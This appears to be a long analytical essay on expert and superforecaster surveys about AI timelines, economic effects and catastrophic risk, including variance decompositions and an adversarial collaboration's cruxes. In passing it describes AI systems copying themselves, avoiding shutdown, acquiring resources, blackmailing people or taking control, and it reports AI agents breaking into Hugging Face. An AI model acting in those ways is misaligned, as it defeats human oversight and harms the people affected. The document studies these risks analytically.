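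These figures do not measure what AI researchers in general believe. People often choose to work on a risk because they think it is high, and the organisers of such a meeting invite people who work on it. Suppose, for example, that one researcher in ten puts the risk at 40% and the rest put it at 5%, so the average is 8.5%. If the more worried researchers are nine times as likely to attend, they make up half of those present, which raises the average at the meeting to 22.5% without anyone changing their mind or answering dishonestly.

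Selection probably also made the answers more alike than they would be in a wider group, because people who expect AGI much later have less reason to make AI risk their career. Half of the attendees gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI, which the survey defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

Even in this group, expected dates explain little of the disagreement about risk. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates. Some of the rest comes from respondents interpreting the question differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely, and added that such disempowerment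 might not be bad.

The question also combines outcomes that this survey's respondents might explain in opposite ways. Permanent disempowerment could mean a future controlled by AI or one driven by evolutionary competition. A respondent who answers 25% might expect only one of these, and the answer doesn't show which. The respondents' priorities suggest that they were also thinking about people using AI to seize power. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing this, while opinion on misaligned AI leaned slightly towards less effort.

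### Forecasts under three kinds of AI progress

A better design is to ask the same people for forecasts under several stated conditions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) to find out whether experts disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. If so, a sceptic and an enthusiast who expected the same technology would make similar economic forecasts.

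Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. It described three levels of AI capability in 2030:

- Slow: AI is a useful assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
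- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as quickly as people.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

All participants gave each scenario a probability, and the economists' averages were 39% for slow, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid. Participants then forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on everything they believed about AI and then assuming each scenario in turn. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median forecasts for 2050 follow.

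| Group | Annual growth, all beliefs | Annual growth, if rapid | Participation, all beliefs | Participation, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58% | 55% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' forecasts imply a US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. This is a big difference, but far short of the 30% annual growth that some formal growth models allow. The economists' main reason for not expecting faster growth was that industry took decades to make good use of electricity and computers, and they expected AI to spread slowly too. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, reports that people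 who forecast the highest growth tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. These are different mechanisms, and each could operate at the same level of AI capability.

### Splitting the variance into four parts

Karger and colleagues extended the law of total variance to measure how much of the spread in the forecasts came from each source. Respondents had given 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for their overall forecast and for their forecast under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each set of percentiles, then used these distributions and the probability of rapid progress to calculate each person's implied forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.

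Let Y be an outcome such as growth in 2030. Let R be 1 if progress is rapid and 0 if it is slow or moderate, and let I be a forecaster picked at random. The total variance is:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

The first term is how unsure a typical forecaster is about the outcome when told the scenario. The second is how much forecasters' averages differ when they assume the same scenario. The third comes from each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and the fourth from forecasters giving the scenarios different probabilities. If Cunningham is right, the fourth term should be large compared with the second.

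An example in the paper shows that the method could have produced that result. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%, respectively. Both are fairly sure of the growth rate in each case, with standard deviations of 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise. The third and fourth terms account for 89% of the variance. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress contributes 11%, and disagreement about growth in a given scenario 3%.

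The experts' real answers looked quite different. These are the shares for economists and AI experts together:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 79.1% | 69.1% | 84.0% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 15.5% | 26.3% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
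| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The last two rows together show that differences between the scenarios explain 5.4% of the variance in growth for 2030 and 4.6% for 2050 (the rows don't add up exactly because of rounding). For growth in 2030, disagreement within scenarios is about forty times as large as disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities, and for participation in 2050 it is more than a hundred times as large.

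The most striking change is in participation, where the standard deviation of the experts' averages within a scenario rises from about 1.5 percentage points for 2030 to about 4.9 for 2050. Each expert's own uncertainty grows much less, from about 3.6 points to 4.6. The experts are therefore less sure about the later date, and they also disagree more about what will happen. But for the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households, disagreement within scenarios rises only from 15.9% of the variance to 18.7%.

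One reason the scenarios explain so little is that the experts think rapid progress is unlikely. With two scenarios, the part of the variance that comes from the difference between them is:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)²

Here p is the average probability of rapid progress, and m₁ and m₀ are the average outcomes with and without it. A small p makes the whole term small, but the share is low mainly because forecasts overlap too much across scenarios for the scenario to determine the outcome. Even if the experts had given rapid progress a 50% chance and kept their forecasts within each scenario the same, the share for growth in 2030 would have risen only from 5.4% to about 9%.

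### Why this is not a clean measure of economic disagreement

These results suggest that experts have different models of how AI affects the economy, and the written explanations support this. Economists who assigned similar probabilities to rapid progress disagreed about how quickly firms would adopt AI, whether new jobs would replace lost ones and how governments would respond. But the second row of the table covers all disagreement that remains once the scenario is fixed, and several sources of that disagreement have nothing to do with economic mechanisms.

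The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so a forecast for 2050 also depends on the twenty years after that. Two experts who both assume moderate progress to 2030 may disagree about whether AI then stalls or automates most jobs by 2040. Their disagreement is about AI progress, but it counts as disagreement within a scenario, and it could account for much of the rise in disagreement between 2030 and 2050. Of the 51.5 percentage points for participation in 2050, 43 come from slow or moderate progress, which leaves the most room for AI to improve later.

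Some of the disagreement may come from questions unrelated to AI. Labor force participation has been falling for two decades as the population ages, and the economists' median forecast for 2050 is 59% even with slow AI progress. Experts who disagree about immigration or retirement ages would give different forecasts even without AI. Karger and colleagues estimate that, under rapid AI progress, AI accounts for only about half of the fall in participation.

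Combining the slow and moderate progress scenarios understates the effect of AI, but probably not by much. The economists' median forecasts for growth in 2030 were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate. Treating the two scenarios separately would raise the share of variance in the economists' forecasts that scenarios explain from 5.1% to about 8%.

The handling of extreme answers could matter more. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year so that a few forecasts would not dominate the variance, although some AI experts had forecast more than that. The cap leaves out explosive growth, as did Rennert and colleagues' trimming of their growth paths. Karger and colleagues also had to drop mathematically inconsistent forecasts, including 24% of the AI experts' forecasts for participation in 2050. Forecasts tend to be inconsistent when someone gives rapid progress a high probability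 but reports little overall uncertainty. Some of these people may see the largest differences between the scenarios, and if so, leaving them out makes the scenarios look less important.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past trends. Cunningham's claim could still be true of the most extreme public forecasts, because no scenario matched the views of people who expect AI far beyond the rapid scenario or no useful progress at all.

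Even a perfect decomposition would miss differences between causal models that lead to the same forecast. Suppose one economist expects AI to destroy many jobs but governments to create new ones, while another expects AI to have little effect on employment. They may both forecast participation of 58%, so the variance between them is zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, in another survey, experts and superforecasters often predicted similar amounts of progress for very different reasons. Some thought the rush to build data centres was a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies greatly increase their revenue without hiring.

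To isolate the economic disagreement, researchers could describe AI capabilities through 2050, specify the population's size and age, and ask for the same forecasts. They could also vary one mechanism at a time, for example by telling half the respondents that firms adopt AI as quickly as they adopted smartphones. The remaining spread in forecasts would be much better evidence of how the experts' models of the economy differ.

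### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks many of the same people for new forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025, and it is due to run for three years. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company employees. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters were in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence. Some of the panel's questions have already resolved, so researchers can score those forecasts.

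In February 2026, LEAP members answered a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample, but the median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both. The samples were made up of different economists, so this is not a controlled experiment, but we would expect this result if beliefs about AI progress have only a small effect on near-term growth forecasts.

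#### A predicted vote reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, panel members had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had best matched each of the three scenarios. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the figure is a predicted share of the panel's votes, not a probability.

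Two panel members can give the same estimate of how many of the panel will predict rapid progress, yet disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose one member thinks it has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to predict it if it is going to happen and 10% if it isn't. This member expects an average of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Another member is certain that progress will be moderate but also expects 24% of the panel to predict rapid progress. The first member's best answer is 24% if the scoring rule penalizes the square of the error, but 10% if it penalizes the size of the error, because 10% is by far the likelier result.

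Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected it. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, now says that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. The original numbers are still hard to interpret because some members probably made the same mistake when they answered, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to it.

It made sense to ask people to predict the vote, because researchers can count the votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions, even if people disagree about whether progress was rapid. Asking for the probability of each scenario as well would have kept that advantage and shown what people believed about AI. The scenarios also had no option below "slow", so someone who expected AI to stall had to choose it. "Slow" therefore covers everything from a complete halt to household robots that can unload a dishwasher.

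#### Dates for AGI

In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panel members estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year when this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

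The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but chose 2047 as the year. Because both years assume that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance reaches 50% later. An expert who gave both median answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same assumption, the median expert's year for a 75% chance was 2065, which gives an overall chance of 60% by then. If the chance rises in a straight line between those two points, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

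People at the safety summit gave a median date of 2033 for a definition of AGI that includes physical work. Including physical work should make AGI harder to achieve, so a difference in definitions can't explain why their date is so much earlier. Selection probably explains much of the gap, but that doesn't show which group is right. The LEAP report is also confusing, because a footnote defines AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

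The panel's views on AI's eventual importance changed only slightly. In 2025, members predicted how AI would rank in 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. When they answered again about nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. People can hold fairly stable views about how much AI will matter while disagreeing by decades about when it will arrive.

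#### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave, from May and June 2026, asked about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe related to AI:

| By the end of | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
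|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The risk by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A variance decomposition would make this difference look small, as it does for other rare events. If rapid progress has a 20% chance and we treat everything else as slow, the overall risk is 3.6%, and the difference between the scenarios accounts for only about 3% of the variance. Likewise, the scenarios' small shares of the variance for growth and participation don't mean that the speed of AI progress is unimportant.

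These forecasts are conditional, so the fivefold ratio is not necessarily the effect of faster AI progress alone. Someone who imagines rapid progress may also imagine an arms race and weak regulation, which would add to the risk. Slowing AI through a treaty might therefore reduce the risk by more or less than the table suggests.

The answer also depends heavily on the threshold for harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Experts can therefore be fairly confident that AI will cause a serious accident or attack and still consider a global catastrophe unlikely. Neither figure is comparable to the 25% from the safety summit. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, that would count under the summit's question but not under LEAP's. An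 AI-designed disease that killed a fifth of humanity would count under LEAP's question, but not under the summit's if the survivors recovered and stayed in charge.

Experts also disagreed about what makes a catastrophe AI-related. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI would remain serious by themselves. Two people could expect the same nuclear war in 2060, in which AI helps assess the threat, and only one might count it as AI-related.

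Optimists and pessimists in this wave agreed that faster progress raises the risk by giving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the first serious accidents would prompt strict safety rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

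## What a structured debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters found

In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk spent eight weeks in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work with moderators to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. A survey can't show whether a disagreement would survive a long argument, because respondents don't have to answer one another. The main account of the collaboration is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which was followed by an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

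The project grew out of a 2022 tournament in which four months of discussion hardly changed the views of either specialists or superforecasters (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

### Who took part and what they did

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed about the risk from AI. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others with research experience who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected each to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

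The sceptics began by reading the case for worrying about AI. Both groups then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour each on four. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

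The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

| Probability of existential catastrophe | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
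| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate probably caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began.

Forecasts also varied widely within each group. The highest final forecast among the sceptics was 20,000 times the lowest, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 170. Sceptics whose forecasts differ that much probably don't share a causal model.

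At the end, each participant listed the best three arguments on each side. Both groups summarised their opponents fairly well, which is moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics tended to see extinction, rather than survival, as the outcome that needs a long series of events. The omission matters because switching between these two structures in a probability tree can turn a 26% risk into a 74% risk.

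### Powerful AI by 2100, but who will be in charge?

The two groups agreed about how capable AI will become, but agreed less about how widely it will be used. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that such AI will be developed but not widely deployed, for example because of cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

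The two groups disagreed about when, if ever, AI would take control from humans. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

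For these groups, then, AI capability in 2100 is a model-robust question, but control in 2100 is model-sensitive. The dates don't show what would replace human control. AI could become the main force in an AI-controlled future or in a competitive evolutionary future where AIs struggle against one another. Some participants said that displacement would not necessarily be bad.

The sceptics expected centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI in charge, for several reasons. The last few difficult tasks can take a long time to automate, as with self-driving cars, and physical skills might lag behind cognitive ones. AI might also remain a tool, stay under the control of human institutions or other AIs, or gradually merge with humanity in a way that neither answer to the question describes.

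### Four differences in what the groups expected

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four expectations that drive much of the disagreement about risk.

The groups disagreed about how long AI will take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant domain. Sceptics expected firms to adopt AI slowly and thought a real threat would require major advances in robotics. Concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research. They also thought AI could bribe or blackmail people to act for it instead of using robots.

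The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. Sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no reason to think them much more likely than the many harmless ones. One pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI could kill people without hating them, by using up the Earth's resources for some other purpose. They were also more inclined to accept the argument that power is useful for almost any goal.

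Sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain very difficult even for an advanced AI, because some people live in remote places. This explains only part of the disagreement, because the groups also gave different forecasts for a disaster that could leave many survivors. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100, the median was 1% among sceptics and 32% among the concerned. The ratio between the groups is 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe.

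The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond. Sceptics expected early signs of danger to lead to safeguards, whereas concerned participants expected competition to make AI companies careless. LEAP panel members were still divided over much the same question in 2026.

These expectations rested on different views about evidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, based on an interview with Karger, sceptics tend to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call these worldview differences that go beyond AI, but the participants debated only AI, so the study can't show whether they reason differently about other subjects. Another commenter on the summary suggested that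 the concerned group relied on theory because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a general preference for theory.

### Is the thousand-year agreement real?

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered more kinds of harm over a longer period. The harms were extinction caused by AI, a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level, and very low well-being, defined as a score below 4 out of 10 in the median country (the actual score for 2020–2022 was about 5.7). The median probability that AI would cause at least one of these within 1,000 years was 30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

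Suppose the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly hazard, meaning the same chance of disaster in every year that one has not yet happened. The probability for the first 77 years, from 2023 to 2100, would then be:

1 − 0.70^(77/1000) = 2.7%

The sceptics expected more risk this century than a constant hazard implies. They put the probability of the broader set of harms before 2100 at 7.6%. This is the forecast to compare with the constant-hazard figure, because the 30% includes disasters that most people would survive, while the sceptics' 0.12% covers only existential catastrophe.

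The survey also split the 1,000 years into three periods. The yearly rates below, calculated from the medians, give the chance of such harm in each year if none has happened before.

| Period | Concerned | Yearly rate | Sceptics | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |
| Never in 1,000 years | 60% | | 70% | |

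The sceptics' figures add up to about 110% because each is a separate median, so the yearly rates are only rough. Even so, the two groups clearly disagreed about timing. The concerned group expected nearly all the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected the yearly risk to peak in the following century.

If humanity gets through this century without any of these harms, the sceptics' forecasts for the rest of the 1,000 years are more pessimistic than the concerned group's. The concerned group's figures imply a 6–8% chance of one of these harms in that time. The sceptics' figures imply 24–35%, depending on whether we use their total or add up the periods.

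The groups also had different harms in mind, at least for this century:

| AI-related outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (sum of three routes) | 15.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly through human misuse of AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |

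The sceptics attribute most of the risk they forecast to people living in bad conditions, for instance under a worldwide surveillance state, while the concerned group attributes most of the risk it forecasts to extinction.

The similar totals show that the sceptics did not regard AI as harmless, and several said that even a 1% risk was high. But the two groups disagreed about when the harm would happen and, for this century, what it would be. The survey did not break down harms after 2100 by type, so the sceptics may have expected those to be closer to the concerned group's scenario.

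### Why answers to "will it ever happen?" converge

With a constant yearly hazard h, the probability that something happens within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. This approaches 100% for any h above zero. Two people whose yearly hazards differ tenfold will therefore end up agreeing if the period is long enough:

| Period | Hazard of 0.1% a year | Hazard of 1% a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 9.6% | 8.6 points |
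| 77 years | 7.4% | 53.9% | 46.5 points |
| 1,000 years | 63.2% | Over 99.9% | 36.8 points |
| 5,000 years | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | 0.7 points |

The gap between the two forecasts grows before it shrinks, so a longer period does not always make them more similar. When it does, their agreement is no evidence of whether the forecasters were right to disagree about the next decade.

Totals of 30% and 40% are too far from 100% for this to be the whole explanation. Forecasts can also converge if the danger comes from a single transition that people expect at different times. Suppose two people both think the transition to AI dominance carries a 40% risk of disaster, but one expects the transition in 2045 and the other in 2450. Their forecasts will be far apart for 2100 but the same for 3023. The sceptics' forecasts for this century don't fit this explanation well, because most of the harm they expected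 would come long before their median date for AI dominance.

### Measuring what a crux is worth

To find out which early evidence would matter most, Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of each crux in two ways. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. If U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and C is the crux happening, then:

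VOI = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For example, suppose Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer to this crux is worth 2.1% as much to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. A variance decomposition gives almost the same share, 2.2%. The share is small, even though the crux could move her forecast by eight points, because either answer leaves her very unsure about 2100.

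The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. With a and b for their probabilities, the disagreement is:

G = D[a, b] + D[b, a]

The value of discrimination is G now minus the average G after the crux resolves. To calculate that average, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's probabilities for the crux using the geometric mean of their odds. A negative value means the two people are expected to disagree more after the crux resolves.

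One crux could sometimes settle much of an argument. Suppose Alice gives AI doom a 60% chance and Bob gives it 1%, but both would say 60% if they knew AGI was coming. Alice is 99% sure it will come, and Bob is 99% sure it won't. If AGI comes, they will agree completely. If it doesn't, Bob's forecast will fall to 0.4% while Alice's stays at 60%, leaving them slightly further apart. Averaged over the two cases, learning the answer would reduce their disagreement by about 40%. A good crux could have had a similar effect on the real groups if they had agreed on how dangerous some development would be and disagreed mainly about whether it would happen by 2030.

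### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The strongest crux due by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. To show its effect, Rosenberg and colleagues use the pair with the median result, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

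| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Probability that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The combined probability that evaluators find the abilities is about 22%, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 points, but the 5.35% is a share of G, which uses logarithms. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points, a fall of about one point.

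If evaluators find the abilities, Blake's and Yael's forecasts will move further apart, because Yael's will rise much more. The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

The effect is small largely because a consistent forecaster's forecast today equals the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Yael therefore can't expect to move towards Blake on average. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's own 31.5% probability for the crux, and falls to about 20.9 using Blake's 15%. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast above 1%.

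The date is another reason, because whatever happens by 2030, seventy years remain in which alignment, regulation or the balance of power could change. Assuming evaluators do find the dangerous abilities, the median forecast was 1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what these abilities would lead to, rather than whether they will appear. But the two groups might also have imagined different events, with sceptics picturing a model that barely met the criteria and concerned participants picturing one that could resist a government.

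The most informative crux for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The crux about alignment researchers was uninformative for the median sceptic, and it was expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Forecasters seem to have treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of good new evidence.

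Resolving the debate between growth models would not resolve the disagreement about catastrophe either. The median chance given to world output growing by more than 15% in a year by 2070 was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, and every concerned participant gave a higher chance than every sceptic. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

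### How far the results apply

With eleven people in each group, a few different participants could have changed the results. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the participants, the concerned group's top few cruxes stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise. Because the organisers recruited people for their opposing views, the gap between 0.12% and 20% is not an estimate of how far apart AI experts and superforecasters are in general.

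The conditional forecasts were also unstable. Participants were asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. The median answer among concerned participants was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying more attention. The 5% figure depends on people knowing how they would react to evidence, and these cases suggest that they often don't.

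The forecasts date from 2023, and at least one of the cruxes has probably happened since. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 10%, that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem or one of several other famous problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Participants had said that such a success would hardly affect their forecasts. The medians if it happened were 0.12% for sceptics and 20% for the concerned, the same as the two groups' medians at the end of the project.

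In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This is closer to what sceptics said would worry them, since many had doubted that AI would seek power without being told to. It does not settle the strongest crux, which also requires evaluators to conclude that models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

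## What scored forecasts say about which models to trust

Many people who disagree about AI in 2100 have also made predictions about the 2020s, and some of those have now turned out right or wrong. If one side had done consistently better on these early predictions, we would have some reason to trust the causal model behind its longer-range forecasts. So far, the early results are much better evidence about how fast AI is improving than about who will control it.

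### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of these predictions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which led to the debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages they discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive:

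| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Outcomes will not settle this disagreement for a long time. The superforecasters gave a 99.97% probability that AI will not have wiped out humanity by 2050, and the AI experts gave 98.9%. Survival until then would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.01.

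For dates after 2030, the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would forecast. People who were good at this tended to give lower risks. Among the best fifth, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though that group included only five experts. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's answers, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

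The teams argued mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe. In a survey after the tournament, when participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough, because the question that assumed AGI covered extinction from any cause. But it suggests that even if fast progress convinced everyone that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate would still be about six times the superforecasters'.

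### How the early predictions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had given these probabilities to four AI results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
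| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the four outcomes probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence, favouring the experts by a factor of about 3. If they were independent, the factor would be about 65.

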